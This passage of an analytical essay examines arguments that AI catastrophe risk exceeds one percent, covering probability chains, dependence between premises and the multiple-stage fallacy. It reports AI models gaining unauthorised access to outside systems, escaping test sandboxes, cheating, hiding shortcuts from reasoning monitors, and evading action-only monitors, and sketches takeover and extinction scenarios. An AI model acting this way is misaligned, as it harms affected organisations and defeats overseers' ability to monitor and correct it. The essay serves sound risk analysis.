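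To monitor AI models, researchers have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer or act. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found that this method is becoming less dependable. Leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

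Developers can accidentally make the problem worse. During one training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A monitor reading the reasoning would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

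On the other side, people did find some failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed its own transcripts and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI also caught the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol through internal monitoring and told METR about it. Anthropic has since built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment, block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

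These successes have limits as evidence. Anthropic found the summer's intrusions by reviewing transcripts after the models had reached the outside systems. The Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay before anyone detected and reported the false tip. Such a delay does little harm when the failure is a message that ends up in a spam folder, but it could be decisive if a system were copying itself to other computers.

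We can't tell from the failures people have found how many they missed. The Decoder quotes METR's view that the obvious misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol is partly reassuring, because more serious problems would probably show up too. METR added that a much better-behaved successor could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose monitors catch 90 failures one year and 9 the next. The model may have failed 100 times in the first year and 10 in the second, with monitors catching 90% each year, or it may have failed 100 times in both years, with monitors missing 91 in the second.

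To tell these cases apart, researchers need tests in which they know that a model is trying to hide something. The UK institute ran one such test, in which it told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes. Recent models were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. Because the models were following an instruction, the result is evidence about their ability to evade a monitor, not their inclination to do so.

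Outside inspection could help. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes an agreement that gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors inside large banks. METR has already helped in a smaller way by concluding that Anthropic's public risk report for August had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. But few companies allow anything similar. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol.

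The recent evidence on monitoring makes this premise more probable, but how probable it was before that evidence is unknown. Current systems fail often and visibly enough for people to catch many of their failures. The example's 30 percent applies to future systems, which might be much better at hiding their failures, though people might also monitor them much more closely.

### Recovery, disempowerment and extinction

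The last premise, that humans cannot recover, covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe separate paths to extinction and permanent disempowerment. On the path to extinction, a failure spreads, people fail to stop it, it becomes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and then efforts to preserve or restore human life also fail. Permanent disempowerment doesn't require a disaster. People hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose the ability to influence the results, and finally lose any realistic way to take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence. For example, delegation by itself is not disempowerment as long as people can still overrule or replace the systems they use. They do not estimate the probability of either path.

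In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the research organisation RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They could neither show that AI would definitely threaten extinction by any of these routes nor rule it out. They thought an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to get people's help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

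Their caution reflects how hard it is to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places and all of them warned. But most of RAND's scenarios start from a world where people can still organise a defence. Extinction would be much easier to bring about if humans had already lost control permanently, because the survivors of a first attack could not count on governments, laboratories or supply lines, and the AI could take as long as it liked.

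The argument has almost no evidence about whether an AI system able to cause human extinction would have a reason to do so. A system in control might kill everyone to stop people from building a rival, or to take the land and energy that keep them alive. It could also cause extinction unintentionally, if its heavy industry grew large enough to make the planet uninhabitable. But sparing people might take very little of a powerful system's resources. The system might also need human workers for a long time, and training on human writing and human approval might leave it with some concern for people even if its other goals were wrong. All of these considerations are plausible, and no experiment on present systems shows how they would balance. In the opening example, the chance that permanent loss of control kills everyone would have to be about 79 percent for the extinction risk to stay above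 one percent. Neither the RAND study nor Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis supports a figure that high or a very low one.

### The human response so far

Recovery also depends on what people do once they see a danger, and there is some evidence about this from 2026. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning work while it improved security and monitoring. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

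On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted this. The delay is evidence against the view that companies in a race can never hold back, but its effect may be tiny. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In the same weeks that Amodei was calling for a slowdown, METR's researchers measured a doubled rate of progress at Anthropic. Similarly, OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely, but it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

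Governments have mostly relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. In December the White House said they would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By early December, members of Congress had also made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another would let the government order limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

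This is a faster reaction than a pessimist might have predicted, given that the incidents behind it killed nobody. It suggests that a more serious warning would produce a stronger response. But all these measures are meant to prevent a disaster, and they came while people were in full control of the systems. They are much better evidence about whether anyone would act on a warning in time than about whether people could regain control from a system that had already taken it. The slow pace of legislation matters more if the pace of AI progress has doubled, because an 18-month delay would then allow about as much progress as three years did at the old rate.

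The arrival premise now has the strongest support of the four, both from measurements inside a leading company and from what AI systems can already do. The claim that humans could not recover still rests mostly on argument, especially the step from losing control to everyone dying.

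## What dependence between premises does to the floor

The opening example multiplied 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 to get 1.26 percent. The multiplication is correct if each number after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. But if the four are marginal probabilities, perhaps because the author took them from four experts who each considered one step alone, the probability that all four steps hold could be anything from 0 to 20 percent.

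### The range that marginal probabilities allow

In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, transformative AI arrives in 70, dangerous misaligned goals appear in 30, a failure goes unnoticed in 30, and humans cannot recover in 20.

All four steps can happen together in at most 20 futures, because the rarest step happens in only 20. The steps are missing from 30, 70, 70 and 80 futures respectively, which adds up to 250. Since there are only 100 futures, every one of them could lack at least one step, so the minimum is zero.

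For any four probabilities a, b, c and d, the chance that at least one step fails to happen is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b) + (1 − c) + (1 − d). Subtracting that from 1 gives the lower limit:

max(0, a + b + c + d − 3) ≤ P(all four) ≤ the smallest of a, b, c and d

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that they cannot be narrowed using the marginal probabilities alone.

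Four marginal probabilities guarantee a joint probability of at least one percent only if they add up to at least 3.01, an average of 0.7525. Six must average at least 0.835. Arguments for a floor use modest numbers, which always fall well short of these averages. If Carlsmith's six numbers were marginal probabilities, they would allow any joint probability from 0 to 40 percent.

An author who has only the marginal probability of each step also has to address how the steps depend on each other. If the steps are independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability that all the steps happen. The product is too low if the steps are positively dependent, meaning that one step happening makes another more likely, and too high if they are negatively dependent, meaning that it makes another less likely.

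### A hard world and an easy one

Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures: training does not align the AI, monitoring misses the problem, and an attempted shutdown fails. Suppose also that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each failure has a probability of 0.6 if alignment is hard and 0.05 if it is easy, and the three failures are independent within each case.

| | Hard world | Easy world | True probability | Averages multiplied |
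|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| First two failures | 36% | 0.25% | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| All three failures | 21.6% | 0.0125% | 10.8% | 3.4% |

Someone who considers each failure separately will give it a probability of 32.5 percent, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 3.4 percent. The true probability of all three failures is more than three times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the hard world.

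The chain rule gives the right answer if the person updates along the way. After one failure, the probability of being in the hard world rises from 50 to 92 percent, so the second failure has a chance of about 56 percent. After two failures it is over 99 percent, and the third failure has a chance of almost 60 percent:

0.325 × 0.558 × 0.596 ≈ 0.108

Treating dependent failures as independent can put an estimate on the wrong side of one percent. Suppose the hard and easy worlds are equally likely, and each of three failures has a 35 percent chance in the hard world and a 5 percent chance in the easy one. Each failure then has an average chance of 20 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.8 percent. If the failures are independent within each world, the actual chance that all three happen is 2.15 percent.

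Positive dependence is strongest when one step cannot happen without another. For example, transformative AI cannot have dangerous goals unless it exists. If 0.3 is the marginal chance that transformative AI with dangerous goals appears this century, it already includes the chance that transformative AI arrives, so multiplying by 0.7 counts arrival twice. Dropping the 0.7 raises the product in the opening example from 1.26 to 1.8 percent.

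### When one step makes the next less likely

Severe misalignment may be easier to notice than a subtle fault. Suppose half of new AI systems are severely misaligned and the other half have a lesser fault. Testers miss the problem in 5 percent of the severely misaligned systems and 35 percent of the others, or 20 percent overall. Multiplying 0.5 by the overall miss rate of 0.2 gives 10 percent as the share of systems that are severely misaligned and get past the testers. The correct share is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percent.

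A small effect of this kind would bring the opening example below one percent. If its second 0.3 is the marginal chance that a failure goes unnoticed, and that chance is 0.23 for misaligned systems, the total falls to 0.97 percent.

But severe misalignment can be hard to notice. Unlike a system with an ordinary bug, a misaligned system that knows testers are looking for bad goals has a reason to hide its own. If it is capable enough to hide them well, the dependence between the premises becomes positive.

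Warning shots can also produce negative dependence, since frequent early misbehaviour may lead people to take stronger precautions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith allows for this in his fourth premise, that deployed systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage. He gives it only 65 percent partly because it requires that people have not responded adequately to earlier warnings. He also says the premise is much more likely if people have strong incentives to build these systems and safe ones are much harder to build. His 65 percent therefore already includes dependence in both directions, and a reader who lowered it further because of warning shots would count them twice.

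Precautions can also backfire. Grossi imagines a warning shot that leads to an attempted ban, after which funding for AI research dries up. Powerful AI arrives anyway, mainly because AI systems improve themselves, and by then the methods for controlling it are out of date. The new system might also learn that humans had tried to prevent its existence and conclude that they were a threat. Grossi compares this scenario to nuclear power, where accidents may have held back research into safer reactors. If the ban failed, alignment and oversight would then be more likely to fail too. This link depends on the ban stopping safety research, and a ban that spared it could have the opposite effect.

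### Shared uncertainty

In Grossi's story, one event affects another. In the example with hard and easy worlds, the failures are dependent only because nobody knows which world is real. Within each world, a mistake in monitoring has no effect on whether the shutdown works. But it is evidence that alignment is hard, so it changes the probability a person should give to the shutdown failing.

Cappelen and colleagues compare their four protections to four coins that humanity tosses in turn, surviving if any of them lands heads. Each coin has its own bias. If people know the biases, one toss tells them nothing about the next. But suppose one mint made all four coins, and its coins land tails either 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time, with equal probability. Each coin considered alone then has a 50 percent chance of tails, and four of those multiply to 6.25 percent. The true chance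 of four tails is much higher:

(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.328, or 32.8 percent

The two kinds of coin match the paper's pessimist and its strong optimist. Someone who thinks these two views equally likely would give any single protection a 50 percent chance of working, like the moderate optimist, but should put the probability of destruction at 32.8 percent instead of 6.25 percent. If this person estimated each protection's chance of working on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed, the estimates would be 50, 18, 11 and 10 percent.

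Engineers call this kind of dependence state-of-knowledge correlation. Deng (2018) notes that a calculation using average values often gives about the same result as a full simulation if the simulation leaves this correlation out. In the two-step example used to explain Bates's simulation, each step had a true chance of 2 percent or 50 percent, and independent uncertainty about them gave a total of 6.76 percent. If the two steps always have the same chance, the total rises to 12.52 percent, the average of 0.04 percent and 25 percent.

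Carlsmith's estimate has the same limitation. His total varied less when he sampled values for his premises than when he set them all low or all high, but he warned that sampling missed some correlations. If he has misjudged how hard alignment is, several of his numbers may be wrong in the same direction. That possibility makes totals near either end of his range more plausible than independent sampling would suggest.

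Shared uncertainty and a causal link between events can raise a person's total by the same amount, but research affects them differently. The 10.8 percent in the three-failure example would fall to 0.0125 percent if researchers discovered that alignment was easy, and rise to 21.6 percent if they discovered that it was hard. If one failure causes another, research can reveal the link, but removing it requires changing the system, for example by making sure the shutdown does not rely on the monitoring.

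### Protections that fail for the same reason

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If disaster requires all ten to fail and the failures are independent, its probability is one in ten billion. If all ten always fail together, its probability is 10 percent, the same as with only one technique.

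Even a rare common cause can add more risk than independent failures do. If there is a one percent chance of some condition that would defeat all ten techniques at once, the probability of disaster is at least one percent, which is 100 million times the figure for independent failures. Adding an eleventh technique does not lower that one percent if the same condition would defeat it too.

An author could also argue for a floor without multiplying many modest numbers, by arguing that there is at least a one percent chance of something that defeats every protection. An intense race between companies or countries is one candidate, because it could make a ban less likely and lead developers to cut spending on alignment and delay shutting down a suspicious system. But the author would have to show that the race could defeat all the protections, not just weaken each one.

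Dung and Mai looked for common causes by checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit current training methods: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using weaker systems to supervise stronger ones. On their analysis, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI becomes extremely capable, or its capabilities jump suddenly.
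- Systems start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- Training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- What a system learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The last condition threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its main drawback is that it would probably be less capable, which developers may not accept.

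Some pairs of techniques share far fewer failure conditions. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge. This could expose a deceptive system, but it could fail if the two collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so collusion is not a problem, but a model that learned to deceive early might evade it. Dung and Mai find only one condition that clearly threatens both techniques, the dangerous carry-over from alignment training.

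The analysis is exploratory, as Dung and Mai say. It identifies conditions under which a technique might fail but doesn't estimate how likely failure is, so two techniques with the same five weaknesses could still fail on different occasions. It also leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that work even when a system is imperfectly aligned. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that techniques relying on the same training process fail independently.

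Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to their four protections as structurally independent, but accept that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Both protections depend on fallible people and equipment, and an AI system in conflict with humans is also harder to control. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that society's defences may look separate but can fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information.

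Software engineers have studied this problem for decades in critical programs, which can be made more reliable by having several teams write their own versions and letting the versions vote on each result. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, start from Eckhardt and Lee's result that even independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the central idea is that some inputs are harder to process correctly than others. A hard input is likely to make several versions fail, just as a hard world is likely to make several protections fail.

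Littlewood and Miller also show that versions fail together less often if the teams use different methods. In theory, such versions could do even better than independent ones, because cases that are hard for one method may be easy for another. AI developers could try to choose protections the same way, but they cannot measure joint failures on thousands of test inputs when the failure is a permanent loss of control.

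### What an argument for a floor has to show

Correlation between Carlsmith's premises is not in itself an objection to his calculation, because probabilities correctly conditioned on the earlier premises already account for it. A critic who thinks correlation makes the total too high or too low has to show that a particular probability does not reflect it.

Multiplying the marginal probabilities of the steps gives a floor only if the author has argued for positive dependence. It would be enough to show that each step is at least as likely given all the earlier steps as it is on its own. Positive dependence between every pair of steps does not guarantee a floor. Suppose three failures each have a 30 percent chance, and each pair happens together 10 percent of the time, slightly more than the 9 percent expected under independence. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 2.7 percent, but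 the chance of all three failures could be zero if any two always frightened people into preventing the third.

The case for positive dependence is fairly strong for technical protections that share a training method, and for steps that cannot happen without earlier ones. It is weaker for steps that depend on how people respond, since a visible failure can prompt them to act. Multiplying marginal probabilities across both kinds of step could give a result that is too low or too high, so the product is not a safe minimum.

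### Checking whether a number is conditional

One way to check a number is to look at the author's reasons for it. Adelstein's 70 percent for better alignment methods was doubtful because his reasons partly repeated those for ordinary training, which is assumed to have failed by that stage of the argument.

Authors can also estimate the same step on the assumption that the previous one did not happen. In the three-failure example, the second failure has a chance of about 56 percent after a first failure and 21 percent after a first success. Someone who gives the same answer in both cases is claiming that the first result is irrelevant to the second, which needs a reason. The two answers also have to agree with the marginal probability:

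0.325 × 0.558 + 0.675 × 0.213 ≈ 0.325

Reversing the order of two steps can reveal a different mistake. In the testing example, 20 percent of systems get past the testers with some fault, including 2.5 percent that are severely misaligned. Severely misaligned systems should therefore make up 12.5 percent of the faulty systems that the testers miss. An author who thinks they make up 40 percent implies that 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent, of all systems are severely misaligned and get past the testers. This contradicts the 2.5 percent figure, so the author has to revise at least one number.

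It can also help to restate the argument with fewer steps. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces his six premises to three: the systems become feasible (65 percent), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35 percent), and deployed systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20 percent). In the longer version, the second of these had 40 percent. He lowers it because the short version no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems, and without those incentives dangerous systems would be less attractive to deploy. A conditional number should change in this way when its condition is removed. Since he gives strong incentives an 80 percent chance, his 35 percent implies about 15 percent for this premise when incentives are weak:

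0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35

Whenever all six original premises are true, the three in the short version are also true, so the short version's total probability should be at least as high. But its numbers multiply to 4.55 percent, and the original six multiply to 5.14 percent. Raising the last number in the short version from 20 to about 23 percent would fix this inconsistency. Carlsmith rounds both totals to 5 percent, and the gap is far smaller than his uncertainty. He doubts that the exercise removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Someone who hasn't seen the longer version would provide a better test.

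## Whether long chains give estimates that are too low or too high

An author can know that each probability should be conditional on the earlier steps and still choose numbers that are wrong in a predictable direction. Yudkowsky thinks long chains nearly always lead to this mistake. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a version of his text on the reference site Arbital, uses a famous failed forecast as its main example.

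### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, from the early free-for-all to an "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each stage. Six 50 percent chances multiply to 1.6 percent, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at no more than 2 percent. By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers for the last two implied a 25 percent chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put his chance at 75 percent.

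Yudkowsky describes three errors:

- Updating too little. Silver probably pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won several states. Silver certainly understood conditional probability, but people update less on a success they imagine than on one they see.
- Ignoring alternative routes. An event may not need every stage on the list. A candidate who has already collected enough delegates does not have to win a fight at the convention.
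- Avoiding extreme probabilities. People favour numbers near the middle, so with enough stages almost anything looks improbable, and a sceptic is tempted to add more. The markets' 75 percent meant something like an 80 percent chance of enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then surviving the convention. Without a market to point to, both numbers might have sounded overconfident.

His conclusion is that people should stop estimating things this way, which he calls "a doomed methodology".

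The example does not support so broad a conclusion. If Silver had used the markets' 75 percent for the last two stages, his forecast would have been:

0.5⁴ × 0.75 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percent

That is three times his original total, but it still implies that Trump would almost certainly lose. The forecast was low mostly because of the first four stages, and one surprising win cannot show that the probabilities for those stages were unreasonable. Yudkowsky allows that a low early forecast may have been justified.

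Silver later wrote that he had "basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. But he had also given a single overall figure about six months before the race was settled, and that was low too, at above zero but considerably less than 20 percent. Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* explains such forecasts differently. Analysts had committed themselves to the theory that party leaders choose the nominee, which made it hard for them to believe polls that favoured Trump. Someone who held that theory would have gone wrong whether they split the forecast into six stages or made a single estimate.

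Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had conditioned each number on the earlier steps and knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had been high enough. He admitted that his first version had several "other" categories that together gave a 75 percent chance of failure for unnamed reasons.

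Kaufman pointed out that two bad examples cannot show whether a method usually helps. Businesses routinely multiply the shares of customers who click, sign up and pay, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. This is a fair defence of multiplication, but businesses can count how many customers complete each step, and nobody can make a similar count for a premise about AI.

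### The objections to Carlsmith's premises

Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* applies this criticism to the six-premise argument. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each of n steps about 50 percent, so the total will be about 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent is close to the geometric mean of those two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects how Carlsmith divided up the argument.

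Carlsmith's version with three premises is a partial answer. His total stayed at about 5 percent because he gave the premises lower probabilities, with a geometric mean of 36 percent, compared with 61 percent in the long version. Someone who gave each step about the same probability in both versions would have got a much higher total from the short one. But Carlsmith was trying to make the two versions agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

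Soares tried both versions himself. With three premises, he gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, for an overall estimate of 77 percent. With six, he gave 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, for an overall estimate of 69 percent. His estimate was eight points lower with the longer list, even though he was watching for the effect.

Carlsmith had also restated his argument as reasons to expect that things would go well. Soares did not think this helped. Humanity avoids the catastrophe in the argument if any one premise is false, so the positive version automatically gives a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. Soares thought a better test would be to list things that survival requires. For example, someone might say that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent), a fairly easy alignment problem (75 percent) and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60 percent). Multiplying these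 gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares did not endorse the numbers, but they seem as moderate as Carlsmith's and imply a far higher risk.

Carlsmith replied that this total depends on whether survival really requires all three. Suppose humanity is certain to survive with all three and has a 20 percent chance without them. Its overall chance is then:

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2 = 0.38

Carlsmith also argued that some claims do require many things to be true. For example, the chance that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, is tiny, and listing the parts shows why. He thought the steps should match the structure of the claim, so a hidden factor that links several steps should be its own premise. In Silver's case, that premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith thought the AI argument needed at least about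 three steps: the technology arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism. Soares expected few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise for a similar reason. The two chains are more informative together than either is alone, because a person who finds both sets of numbers reasonable has contradicted themselves and has to work out which steps they misjudged.

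The surveys described earlier give mixed evidence about whether dividing the question lowers people's answers. In Bates's survey, the total from the separate steps was a tenth of the same people's direct answer, which is the kind of gap Soares would predict. The superforecasters' results fit his account less well. When they worked alone, the product of their medians for Carlsmith's premises was higher than their direct estimate, and after discussion it was lower. Neither survey can show which answer was closer to the truth. The surveys give only limited support to *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a forum post on AI takeover that claims, with 75 percent confidence, that estimates made in stages are systematically too low.

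Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a related complaint. The premises lead readers to ask whether some particular group of AI systems will disempower humanity, but Lifland wanted them to ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. That state could be hard to reach. If 20 developers each had an independent 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it would be only 36 percent. Lifland therefore thought very high probabilities might be right for some of the premises, though readers would hesitate to give them. His own probabilities for the six premises were 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 percent, which multiply to 30 percent.

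Carlsmith agreed that it was important to ask whether anyone would deploy a dangerous system, and that his report could have emphasised this more. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future was too broad a task, because it would include deliberate misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that those were outside the report's scope. Lifland's narrower point is still valid, although the calculation with 20 developers exaggerates it if the developers share methods and tend to succeed or fail together.

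In a later online argument, Yudkowsky cited the report as an obvious case of the fallacy, saying it gave only an 80 percent chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another commenter pointed out that the 80 percent, which comes from the second premise, is the chance of strong incentives to build systems with all three of Carlsmith's properties, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The commenter would have given the premise about 90 percent, and agreed with Yudkowsky that the report suffered from the fallacy. But this premise cannot explain much of the disagreement, since raising it to 100 percent increases Carlsmith's total only from 5.1 to 6.4 percent.

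### Twenty-four steps to survival

Pessimists can make the same mistake. In a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong, a character called Doomimir argues that two dozen things might change when AI systems become more powerful than humans. Methods that worked on weaker systems would have to survive every change on the first try, which he thinks is hopeless. His opponent, Simplicia, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy.

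She supposes that the true chance of some outcome is 90 percent, and that a critic divides it into 24 requirements. A listener who gives each one 95 percent gets:

0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29

To reach 90 percent, the listener would need to give each step about 99.6 percent, because 0.996 is roughly the 24th root of 0.9. Few people would volunteer that number 24 times. A listener who gives each step 95 percent, which sounds confident, sets the chance of failure at each step about eleven times too high.

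Simplicia compares the argument to one that could have been made against AI that makes pictures, that the program must learn what hands look like, what birds look like, and which colours please people, and nobody could get all of this right. But these tasks were not independent, and such programs now exist. One reader objected that developers reached them through many crude versions, and that a bad picture harms nobody. The comparison shows how a list of requirements can overstate difficulty, but it doesn't show that people can succeed at the first attempt when failure is fatal.

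Other readers defended the multiplication. They argued that the chain rule is a theorem, so a wrong total must come from wrong inputs. The author has either treated an optional step as required or failed to condition each probability on the earlier steps. One reader imagined a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans is one in three. Multiplying one third by itself 100 times gives practically zero, but the first blue bean shows that the rest are blue, so every later factor should be 1.

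For AI developers, properly conditioning each step on the earlier ones could raise or lower the probabilities. A team's chance of preventing the next problem should rise if it has prevented every minor problem before it appeared, but should fall with each new case if it has only ever fixed problems after they appeared. Giving 95 percent to all 24 steps ignores both possibilities.

Lists of protections distort estimates the other way. Catastrophe requires every protection to fail, so each added item lowers the estimated risk. Grossi showed this by adding protections to Cappelen and colleagues' list, and splitting one of the original four has the same effect. If someone replaces oversight with monitoring, shutdown switches, rival AI systems and police action, and gives each a 50 percent chance of failing, the estimate falls from 6.25 to 0.8 percent without any new evidence about AI. The estimate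 would stay at 6.25 percent if each of the four new items had an 84 percent chance of failing once the others had failed.

Adding up routes to disaster can also give an estimate that is too high, as a forum writer called TFD explains in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*. If an author lists ten separate routes and gives each 2 percent when the real figure is 0.2 percent, the total comes to 20 percent instead of 2 percent. TFD notes that people rarely write such sums out. Instead, they say there are many ways for something to happen, which hides the overestimate. Ten routes at 0.1 percent each are enough to reach a floor of one percent, and hardly anyone can tell 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent by intuition.

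### Experiments on compound events

Psychologists have studied how people judge events with several parts since long before anyone applied the question to AI. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles, some on a single event and some on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of her bets:

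| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is 50 percent red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red, replacing the marble each time | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, choosing the worse bet both times. They judged the chance of winning a series to be too close to the chance of red on any one of its draws, so they overestimated how likely all seven were to be red and underestimated how likely at least one was.

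The first of these mistakes is the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who judges a six-step story about AI as a whole may give it too high a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps would correct that. An experienced forecaster said in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft that good forecasters often break a question into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen. But the second mistake would make people underestimate the risk if there are many separate routes to catastrophe.

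A good story can make the first mistake worse. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and social justice, and asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory made the same mistake as undergraduates with no training.

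Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher average estimate, 0.47 percent compared with 0.14 percent, even though the second event is a special case of the first. A detailed account of an AI takeover could gain credibility in the same way, because each added detail helps to explain the next.

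In a related study from 1994, Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, reported that an event seems more likely when the question spells out its parts. They asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death. The average estimate for natural causes was 58 percent, but the average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 percent.

This result may explain Silver's forecast better than the marbles do. His six stages were also six ways for Trump to lose, and spelling them out could make losing seem more likely. In the same way, reading six ways an AI catastrophe might fail to happen would lower someone's estimate of the risk, and reading six ways it might happen would raise it. Yudkowsky had complained that Kaufman's revised model was a trick that exploited "unpacking".

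None of these experiments tested estimates like Carlsmith's, which multiply together a conditional probability for each step. The participants judged a compound event directly or chose between bets. Experience might not remove the bias. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that more experience with the component events made people better at telling likely combinations from unlikely ones, but they still overestimated the probability of the combinations. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, and events with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. Results from experiments with marbles may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge a chain of unique events that cause one another.

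To test this directly, researchers could ask experts to forecast many events both in stages and as a whole, then compare the two sets with what happened. Even this test would use ordinary events, whose probabilities are much easier to check than the chance of extinction.

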